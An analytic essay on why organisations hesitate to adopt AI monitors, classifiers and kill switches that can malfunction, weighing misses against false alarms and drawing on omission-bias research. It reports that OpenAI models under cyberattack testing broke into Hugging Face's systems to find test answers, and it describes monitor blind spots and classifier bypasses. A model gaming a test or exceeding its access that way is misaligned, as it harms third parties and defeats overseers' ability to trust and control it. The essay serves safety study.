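# Reluctance to adopt AI safeguards that can themselves malfunction

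## Monitors and shutdown mechanisms, how they fail and how widely they are used

AI safeguards are measures that developers, users or governments add to an AI system to reduce the harm it might do. Some monitor the system, some block particular requests or actions, and some shut it down. All of them can malfunction by raising false alarms, interrupting useful work or sometimes causing harm of their own, and people are often slow to adopt protection with these defects. Much of the research on that reluctance concerns vaccines, airbags and software updates, so applying it to AI requires inference. Whether the reluctance is bias or good sense depends first on basic facts, such as what the safeguards do and how often people use them.

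In July 2026 OpenAI had a relevant safeguard but was not running it in tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Between July 11 and July 13, the models being tested broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

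The safeguard was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes out while working toward an answer. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that this monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads, and the test was a research workload. OpenAI had also deliberately left off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement that the test was meant to estimate the models' maximal abilities, which a classifier that blocks attacks would have hidden. The same excuse hardly applies to the monitor, since a program that only observes would have had little effect on the measurement.

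OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the models' behaviour with the evaluation group METR, treated OpenAI's planned remedies as out of scope. The claim is plausible, but a page would only have alerted staff, not stopped the models. On June 27 a security tool had already alerted OpenAI to odd network activity, which responders traced to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took a compromised service offline, but it resumed its cyber tests on July 7. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently from the staff who handled these alerts.

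### From signal to pause

A monitor is a program or person that watches an AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and raises an alert or blocks a step. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes in general terms how an AI laboratory monitors its coding agents, the AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The automated monitor receives the whole record of a session: the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) and the results. If something in the record looks harmful, the monitor flags it. Other programs may filter the flags before a person reviews any.

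Safety classifiers have the narrower job of sorting a request, an answer or a proposed action into categories, so that the system can block whatever falls into a forbidden one. OpenAI's coding product Codex has a related feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then either blocks it or asks the user. Classifiers and monitors overlap, and the most useful way to distinguish them is by timing. A blocking classifier acts before a step, while many monitors read the record afterwards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking monitors generally stop single actions, which leaves an agent free to keep looking for another route.

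A shutdown mechanism is any means of pausing, throttling or stopping an AI system, whether a person or a program triggers it. Powerful systems have no single off switch. They run across many computers, so companies are building layers of controls that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by workload, agent or type of task, and it now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers an alert unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes.

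The slowest step in stopping an agent may be the human response rather than the monitor. Pistillo and colleagues separate three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to remedy. In a different incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that, so nearly all of the delay came after human review had begun.

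### Four kinds of failure

A safeguard can fail to act, act when nothing is wrong, do damage while working as designed, or serve someone it was not meant to serve.

A miss is a safeguard's failure to act when there is danger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that half of the attacks escaped the monitoring in every trial, and that it reliably caught only eight. It caught the other twelve in some trials but not in others, so an attack that it has stopped once may get past it the next time.

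In a false alarm, the safeguard warns, blocks or stops although nothing is wrong. A classifier that blocks help with hacking can make this mistake because attackers and people investigating attacks send it much the same text. When Hugging Face's own responders were working on the July break-in, guardrails on AI models hindered their legitimate and urgent work.

Harmful side effects can come from a safeguard that is right about the danger. After the incident, OpenAI imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote a later statement in which the company said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Not all of that belongs on the safeguards' account, because the break-in would have required an expensive investigation whatever controls OpenAI chose afterwards.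 The slowdown that the new controls caused does belong there. (Someone who thinks frontier research is moving too fast might not count it as a loss at all, which is one reason why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about a safeguard.)

Shutdown mechanisms can also be used maliciously, because anyone who can stop a system has power over everybody who depends on it. If a switch can freeze all of a company's agents, an extortionist who stole the operator's password could use it about as effectively as the operator. This is an inference from how such products work, not a reported attack, though OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that AI models may attack the control environment itself. Government shutdown powers raise a similar worry. Two bills in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency authority over AI to the Secretary of Commerce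 and the Secretary of Homeland Security respectively. Pistillo and colleagues treat such powers as a possible remedy when a company cannot contain an incident. An official with a political motive could also use them when there was no incident, though this too is a hypothetical risk and not a documented abuse.

A miss makes a safeguard less useful, but the loss would have happened without the safeguard too, unless people had relied on it and dropped some other precaution. False alarms, side effects and hostile use produce safeguard-caused harm, meaning loss that would not have happened without the safeguard. A monitor that misses half of all attacks may therefore still be worth using if it does little damage of its own, while one that catches nearly all of them may not be if it halts a hospital's software every week.

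### Never adopted, partly adopted, switched off

Saying that a company "does not use" a safeguard can mean that the company never installed it, runs it only in some places, or installed it and later turned it off.

Partial adoption is easy to overlook when reported coverage is high. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported that its monitoring left less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered. However, the chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the July tests. METR also found gaps at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring. The monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent passes work.

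Switching off a safeguard can be temporary and reasonable, as when OpenAI disabled classifiers to measure what its models could do. It can also happen gradually. Pistillo and colleagues describe classifiers that let users change which categories of action to block and which exceptions to allow, so a user who tires of interruptions can make the classifier block less and less without ever deciding to remove it. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring" within its own systems.

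People who switch a monitor off may be reacting to its false alarms, but people who have never used one cannot be reacting to false alarms they experienced themselves. The reasons for partial adoption are harder to identify. OpenAI used monitors to read its coding agents' reasoning but left them off its research workloads, so a general dislike of monitors does not explain the omission. Habit, cost, or a belief that the isolated test environment was protection enough might explain it.

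### How common the safeguards are

The best public count of these safeguards covers products on sale and is now almost a year old. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 30 prominent AI agents as it stood on December 31, 2025.

| What the public documentation contains | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation and no stop option | 4 |
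| A "watch mode" for live oversight of critical actions | 5 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No guardrails | 9 |

The four agents with no documented stop option are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms that do have one, the customer can only halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The monitoring row covers usage monitoring as the Index defines it, which tells customers what their agents are doing or consuming. This is a looser standard than monitoring for danger.

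Two smaller surveys of agent software suggest that safeguards are much more common in some form than in a strong form. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), 37 of 38 systems in practical use had at least some human approval step, but only 22 reached L4, the level at which the study compares such systems. All 38 had some form of validation gate, which checks work before it goes ahead, but only seven reached L4. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) compares 12 systems and finds that 11 fully record the output of their tools, while only two have a full gate before the agent submits its work. One of those two is a benchmark's baseline system, not a commercial product. Recording is easier to adopt, presumably because it does not delay anyone.

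Outsiders depend mostly on the leading laboratories for information about what happens inside them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. After automated filtering, people review about 50 of these, or one flag in 2,000. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI claims to monitor its frontier models across "most" deployment settings. Both companies have adopted automated monitoring on a very large scale, with a small amount of human review.

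Public commitments have spread too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. Because the frameworks are plans, the count does not show how many monitors are running or on which systems.

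### Why low use is not yet under-adoption

Under-adoption means using a safeguard less than its expected benefits and costs would justify. The figures above cannot establish it, first because they measure documentation. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They worked from public information, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. An entry of "none found" means the researchers found no public information about a feature, but the product may still have it.

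Some agents also need a given safeguard less than others. Ordinary chat assistants carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt, so a stop button adds little. HubSpot Breeze, one of the four agents without a documented stop, works mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage it can do outside the company. Its actions also require approval unless the customer changes the setting. It therefore seems to need a stop button less than an agent that operates on the open web.

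A safeguard may also not be worth having in its present form. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that stricter rules lower the risk of catastrophe but may block harmless cases, and that human approval adds cost and delay. Bengio and colleagues see the same problem in policy, where acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

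These considerations don't justify every missing safeguard. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved once a task had started. Security researchers had also shown that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as commands. The combination of high autonomy, exposure to hostile material and no easy way to step in is much stronger evidence of under-adoption than an omission in a business product's manual. Even then, the case depends on how much harm a stop option would prevent and how much it would cause, and counting features doesn't measure either.

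## How to tell whether a fallible safeguard is worth having

A safeguard is worth having if the losses it prevents are larger than the losses it causes plus the cost of running it. Someone who accepts the figures and still turns down a safeguard that passes this test is making a mistake, while someone who turns down one that fails it is being sensible. For a safeguard against a single kind of disaster, the rule is to adopt it if

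p·r·L > n·C + h·H + k

The left side is the expected yearly benefit, where p is the chance that the danger arises in a given year, r is the share of such dangers that the safeguard stops, and L is the loss if nothing stops them. On the right side, n is the number of false stops per year, C is the cost of each one, h is the yearly chance that the safeguard itself causes a disaster, H is the size of that disaster, and k is the yearly running cost. r should include only dangers that nothing else would have stopped. A monitor that duplicates a good existing one may have an r close to zero, however many attacks it flags.

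Here is an invented example, for a company that runs AI agents and is considering an automatic shutdown mechanism:

| Item | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented (p·r·L) | 1% × 60% × $10bn | $60m |
| False stops (n·C) | 6 × $2m | $12m |
| Disasters from the safeguard (h·H) | 0.05% × $10bn | $5m |
| Running cost (k) | | $20m |
| Net gain | 60 − 12 − 5 − 20 | $23m |

The company should adopt the mechanism, even though it will sometimes cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. Over 10,000 such years, the company would suffer 100 disasters without the mechanism and about 45 with it (40 that it failed to prevent and five that it caused).

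Some of these figures matter more than others. The mechanism would still be worth having if it stopped only 40% of dangers, or if it produced 17 false stops a year instead of six. But if the yearly chance of danger were 0.6% instead of 1%, the company would be slightly better off without it. Two people whose estimates of that chance differ by less than a factor of two can therefore both reason well and reach opposite conclusions.

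### Extra weight on harm from the safeguard

Some people mind a loss more when the safeguard caused it. The harm weight is the number of times more heavily a chooser counts safeguard-caused harm than equal harm from other sources. If w stands for this weight, the rule becomes

p·r·L > w·(n·C + h·H) + k

The running cost stays outside the brackets because it is an expense the company agrees to pay, not a harm. In the example, the safeguard causes $17m of expected harm a year, and the losses it prevents exceed its running cost by $40m, so the choice reverses when w exceeds 40/17, or about 2.35. Someone who gives extra weight only to the disasters, and treats false stops as an ordinary business expense, would reject the safeguard only if that weight were above 5.6.

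A weight of 2.35 is not outlandish, because many people in an experiment on airbags accepted a higher overall risk of death to avoid a small risk that the airbag itself would kill them. The weight is hard to justify when the losses are all money and all fall on the same company, since a dollar lost to a false stop is worth the same as a dollar lost to an attack. It is easier to defend when the safeguard would injure people the original threat never endangered.

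Someone may refuse a safeguard because they have a high harm weight or because of what they believe about the probabilities. A manager who thinks p is 0.6% would turn down the mechanism in the example even with a harm weight of one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to fix the probabilities or find out what people believe them to be. They can do this in experiments, but usually not from adoption records.

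### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms

Developers can usually reduce misses by making a safeguard trigger more easily, but this also causes more false alarms. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities released in June 2026. When researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often.

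Engineers who design industrial shutdown systems call it a failure on demand if a system does not act when needed and a spurious trip if it acts for no reason. They can reduce both errors by installing several detectors and letting them vote.

Suppose that each monitor misses 20% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless occasions, and that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one monitor doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. If either of two monitors can stop the system, a danger gets through only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (20% × 20%). But a false alarm from either monitor also stops harmless work, so the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%. If both must agree before the system stops, the miss rate rises to 36% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%. Three monitors, any two of which can stop the system, do better than a single monitor on both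 counts.

The last column of the table applies these rates to the earlier example, with the same p, L and C. It assumes 120 harmless occasions a year on which a false alarm might occur, so one monitor produces six false stops a year. It leaves out running costs and any disasters the monitors cause.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 5% | $68m |
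| Two, either can stop | 4% | 9.75% | $73m |
| Two, both must agree | 36% | 0.25% | $63m |
| Three, any two can stop | 10.4% | about 0.7% | $88m |

Using three monitors that vote is worth about $20m a year more than using a single monitor, so the two extra monitors are worth adding if each costs less than about $10m a year to run. If each costs $20m, the company should stay with one.

The cost of a false stop matters even more. If it were $20m instead of $2m, a single monitor would leave the company $40m a year worse off before running costs, while three monitors with voting would still be worth about $72m. The company would be right to refuse the single monitor, but that would not be a reason to reject monitoring altogether.

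### When monitors share a flaw

These results assume that the monitors fail independently. If half of each monitor's misses instead come from a blind spot that all the monitors share, 10% of dangers are invisible to all of them. Two monitors, either of which can stop the system, then miss about 11% of dangers instead of 4%, and adding more monitors of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 10%. Voting provides no benefit if the monitors are exact copies that see the same input.

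Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends imperfect AI checkers on the grounds that their errors can be independent of human errors. If so, a person who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70% would together overlook only 6%. However, if the assistant spots only hazards the person would have noticed anyway, the pair still overlooks 20%. If the person stops looking and relies entirely on the assistant, they overlook 30%, which is worse than having no assistant. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects the mistakes of an AI that only gives advice to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. That is plausible when the person is tired, but less so when neither the person nor the assistant has come across the hazard before. Radpour also treats false alarms as mere friction, which is true only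 when they do little harm.

Tests of Anthropic's classifiers give some idea of how much a second layer adds in practice. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction from a model. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% once a classifier screened what users sent, and 0.5% once another classifier also screened the model's answers. The input classifier stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that got past safety training, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the rest. The output classifier may have stopped a smaller share because it is weaker, or because the two classifiers miss some of the same attacks.

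*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that combining different kinds of detector works better than combining similar ones. It compared classifiers that are separate language models with a probe, a much simpler detector that uses the internal activity of the model it guards. Two separate classifiers tended to give high scores to the same attacks, while the probe's scores matched theirs less closely. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, which needed more compute. This system averages the detectors' scores instead of counting votes, but it benefits from independent errors for the same reason.

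Monitors that all read a model's written reasoning may share a flaw. Reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points to research, some of it from Anthropic, in which the written reasoning did not always accurately reflect a model's goals. If a model leaves its real plan out of its reasoning, three monitors that read nothing else will probably all miss it.

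### What monitoring has cost so far

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which show refusals falling quickly between versions. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the team had put resistance to attack ahead of everything else. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the team applied the same method to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, so the improved version's low refusal rate was partly due to its narrower scope.

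The next version had much smaller drawbacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%. It saves computation by having the probe screen everything and send only about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier for a second look. A flag from the probe doesn't block anyone, so the probe can often be wrong without causing a refusal, and about 99 in 100 of the exchanges it flags go through.

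Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the drop was only about a third, because a version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at just under 0.04%, but took far more compute to run.

The improvement in security is also less certain than the reduction in cost. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous design. At the previous design's rate, they would have found one or two, so the difference could be luck.

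These classifiers look for a narrow range of content. Fable 5's safeguards are much broader, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure cannot be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. Anthropic also made each false alarm less harmful. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers the request, so the user gets a lower-quality answer instead of none. This reduces C in the formula but does not change n.

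Anthropic later made its safeguards intervene less often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported an 85% cut in biology-related switches to the weaker model, two months after launch. In September, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users of Anthropic's new release could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Even if a company was right to reject these safeguards in June because of their false alarms, that decision may have been wrong by the autumn.

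OpenAI's monitoring requires proportionally far more resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use when they run, not 20% of the company's total spending on computing. The share varies a good deal between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the figure reflects internal research.

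The gap between 1% and 20% exists mostly because the two systems do different work. Anthropic's classifiers check whether a conversation contains dangerous content. OpenAI's system starts with similar lightweight detectors, then sends anything suspicious to automated investigators that examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. To decide whether to adopt either system, a company would also need to estimate the losses that system would prevent.

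Good figures for the cost of a false stop are harder to find. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini reports that experts who spoke to Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4m to $15m. The incident was real, so neither cost came from a false alarm. Judging from them, though, $2m seems a reasonable order of magnitude for a needless halt at a leading laboratory. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alert will probably produce some needless halts, particularly since most alarms about rare dangers are false even when the monitor is good.

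### Unknown probabilities

Nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to calculate p. One can instead work out how high p would have to be for the safeguard to be worth having, which is about 0.62% in the invented example, and then ask whether the true figure is likely to be higher. This is easier than estimating p exactly, though it can still be hard.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act without an estimate of the probability of harm. It tightened its security controls around Astra, a model still in development, because early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not "rule out" its highest category of cyber risk. Almost no danger can be ruled out, so this doesn't show how likely the risk was. The decision makes sense if the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of it would justify the controls.

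However, a safeguard may cause disasters as large as those it prevents, so large stakes do not always justify having one. When L and H are equal and enormous, false stops and running costs hardly matter, and the rule simplifies to p·r > h, meaning that the safeguard is worth having if it stops more disasters than it causes. Someone who says that preventing a catastrophe justifies any sacrifice still has to estimate h, which may be as uncertain as p for a shutdown mechanism that nobody has yet used in an emergency.

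The value of r is also uncertain, but because researchers measure it against the attacks they have, while real attackers look for new ones. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers blocked over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, including types left out of their training. Within a year, Cunningham and colleagues had found two broad classes of attack that could get past that generation of classifiers. A safeguard will therefore probably do worse against a determined attacker than it did in testing, unless its developers keep updating it.

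### Choosing the comparison, and who bears the loss

The formula compares having the safeguard with carrying on without it, but that may not be the real alternative. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It says the other option was to hold the model back until the safeguards were better, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The block left biologists much worse off than an unguarded Fable 5 would have, but no worse off than they would have been without the model, and everyone else got it sooner. People who complain about the false alarms and people who defend the launch may simply have different alternatives in mind.

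Adding up losses also hides who suffers them. Biologists bore most of the false alarms from Fable 5's biology block, while the benefit of preventing a biological attack would go to the public. After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. The block might still prevent more loss than it causes, but a researcher who can't use the model because of it isn't irrational to object. Special access for vetted researchers, which Anthropic is developing, would reduce this loss while keeping the block for everyone else.

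Users can also be harmed by a stop that neither they nor the developer chose. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. If that is enough to show the controls were unnecessary, the suspension was a false stop that affected users around the world for almost three weeks. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, since it had good reason to want the controls lifted.

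A developer that counts only its own losses can refuse a worthwhile safeguard without being biased. Suppose the company in the first example paid for every false stop and all the running costs but bore only half the damage from any disaster, with the public bearing the rest. The mechanism would then save the company $30m a year in expected losses and cost it $34.5m. The company would turn it down even with a harm weight of exactly one, although society as a whole would gain $23m a year from it.

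## Omission bias

A company that would bear all the losses itself might still refuse a shutdown mechanism, even if it accepts the figures showing that the mechanism is worthwhile, because installing it would make the company the cause of some of the harm. This would be omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting, or to choose accordingly.

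How people judge acts and omissions can differ from how they choose between them. Someone may think that lying is worse than keeping quiet, yet pick whichever option hurts fewer people when the decision is their own. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, use the word "reversal" for cases in which people prefer a more harmful omission to a less harmful act within a single decision. Such a reversal would keep a worthwhile safeguard out of use. Baron and Ritov call it a bias because it stops people from achieving their own goals, and they think this is true even of people who know about the tendency and stand by it.

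### How many vaccine deaths people accept

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that always prevents the disease but kills some children through side effects. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Someone who wanted fewer deaths would answer 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or 10, while 57% gave a number from 1 to 8, and 23% would accept no vaccine deaths at all. Raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 barely changed the answers, so cost does not explain the reluctance.

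Dividing the 10 disease deaths by the highest number of vaccine deaths a person would accept gives a rough harm weight. Someone who would accept at most five counts a death from the vaccine about twice as heavily as a death from the disease. Someone who would not accept even one has a weight above 10, possibly infinite.

In another experiment, 28 students answered similar questions about their own child and about a vaccination law. Ritov and Baron excluded four who had misunderstood the task. The table gives the average answers about the student's own child and the weights they imply.

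| Situation | Deaths accepted per 10,000 | Harm weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine with fatal side effects | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Same, but only some unidentified children are susceptible | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Same, with a body chemical as the cause | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Vaccine with no side effects that sometimes fails | 7.1 | 1.4 |

When a vaccine fails, the children who die are killed by the flu, which they might have caught without the vaccine. Someone whose only objection was to causing deaths should therefore have accepted 9 in that case, but the average was 7.1. Some of the reluctance in the other cases must therefore come from something else, such as confusion about the task or a general dislike of vaccines. Dividing 7.1 by 5.5 leaves a weight of about 1.3 for harm that the vaccine itself causes. Even this weight may include a dislike of being harmed by a protector as well as a dislike of acting.

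The company in the invented example would install its shutdown mechanism with a weight of 1.3 or 1.8, since the decision reverses only above 2.35. It would refuse with a weight of 3.1, the figure implied by the students' answers when the students knew that a chemical in some children's bodies made the vaccine dangerous. The overall risk had not changed, and nobody could find out which children had the chemical. Ritov and Baron think that when people notice a gap in their information, they want to fill it before they act, even if they can't. Hearing that some children were especially vulnerable to the flu did not make the students more willing to vaccinate, so they were not simply assuming the worst about their own child.

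Similar information is often missing for AI safeguards. An operator might know that a shutdown mechanism will misfire about six times a year but not which customers it will affect. The students were responding to questions about vaccines, so applying their reactions to AI safeguards is an inference. If it holds, a developer that candidly lists what it doesn't know about a safeguard could put customers off, even if the list doesn't change their estimate of the total risk.

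Ritov and Baron also obtained much higher weights, which are less reliable. They asked 40 people how many children in 100,000 would have to die of the flu before the respondents would use a vaccine that killed 10. The average answer was 2,584, for a harm weight of 258. But a single answer of 100,000 would add 2,500 to the average, so one or two people who would never vaccinate could account for nearly all of that average.

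### Moral judgements and actual choices

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested judgement and choice separately. To test judgement, they had 57 students read about John, a tennis player whose opponent in a final is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing as the opponent orders it. John hopes for the same result in every ending. Sixty-five percent of the students rated his silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and 68% made the same distinction in a story about a witness who either lies to the police or withholds the truth.

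Some participants may have suspected that a person who acts has worse intentions, which would be a sensible reason to judge the act more harshly. Spranca and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it. Of the 33 people who agreed that John's intentions were the same either way, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was worse.

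Forty-eight people considered whether to treat an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment would remove this risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. People preferred to do nothing in 13% of the comparisons. When the researchers swapped the percentages, people preferred the treatment, now the more dangerous option, in only 2%.

People would refuse the treatment at these odds only if their harm weight were above 1.33 (20 divided by 15), so only about one comparison in eight revealed a weight that high. The average answer in the vaccine experiment implied a weight of 1.8. The scenarios differ, but people seem more reluctant when they have to name the highest risk they would accept than when they choose between two options. A company deciding whether to install a particular monitor is usually closer to choosing between two options.

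Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online. Each person read only one ending of each story, so they could not compare the act with the omission. People still judged the harmful acts more harshly, by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other. They also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more, so the replication confirms that people judge harmful acts more harshly but does not show how much of the difference is a mistake.

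The replication also covers only the first of the 1991 experiments. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt, so it records no replication of the experiment on choice, which matters more for safeguards.

The evidence on choices is weaker in the wider literature too. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. An earlier poster from the same project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, reported an average of 0.80 from the same number of samples and articles, with very large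 differences between studies. Because the average fell by almost half between the poster and the article, it is not a secure basis for predicting how any particular company will behave.

### Is it an omission, and is it a bias?

Connolly and Reb (2003) argue in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* that the vaccine studies have not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such reluctance would not necessarily be a bias. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate. Someone with a harm weight above one, who considers causing harm worse than allowing equal harm, would have refused unless they had another reason to vaccinate. Most of these people therefore either did not consider causing harm worse or had another reason that outweighed their aversion to it.

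Connolly and Reb also argue that the earlier questions made opposition to vaccination look like the majority view. Ritov and Baron's paper gives this claim some support. It reports that most participants showed no bias, yet 80% of those in the first experiment answered 8 or lower. Both can be true only if many of those low answers reflect something other than bias.

Baron and Ritov defended the bias in a 2004 paper. According to Jamison and colleagues, Baron and Ritov doubted that it would disappear once people were aware of it. In other work, they have also insisted that each participant should see both the act and the omission, so that the intentions are the same in both. Jamison and colleagues' own results support this, because people who saw only one ending read more intention into the acts.

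None of this overturns Connolly and Reb's finding about the majority, but that finding is compatible with Baron and Ritov's 1990 argument that a substantial minority could still damage a vaccination programme or influence policy. Similarly, a minority of managers could block a new safeguard in a company where each of them has to approve it.

Connolly and Reb think expected regret explains people's choices better than omission bias does. Their respondents tended to choose the option they would regret less if it turned out badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their decisions. If the same is true of AI safeguards, a vivid account of an incident that a monitor would have caught should make managers more willing to install one, and a vivid account of a needless shutdown should make them less willing. Neither account should have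 an effect if managers are reluctant only because they dislike acting.

Protecting others can also affect people's decisions when the personal risks are equal. In *Social nudges for vaccination*, Lazić, Kalinova and colleagues (2021) gave 543 people in the UK a scenario modelled on Connolly and Reb's and found that explaining how vaccination protects others made people slightly more willing to be vaccinated.

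Studies of attitudes to real vaccines have had mixed results. According to *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and expected to feel more to blame for side effects. This is a correlation, and existing distrust of vaccines may lead parents to judge harm from them more harshly. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, found no sign that the bias affected how serious people thought side effects were or how well they remembered them. If omission bias does reduce vaccination, it probably does so by changing how people weigh the risks rather than what they notice about them.

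### Doing harm and allowing it

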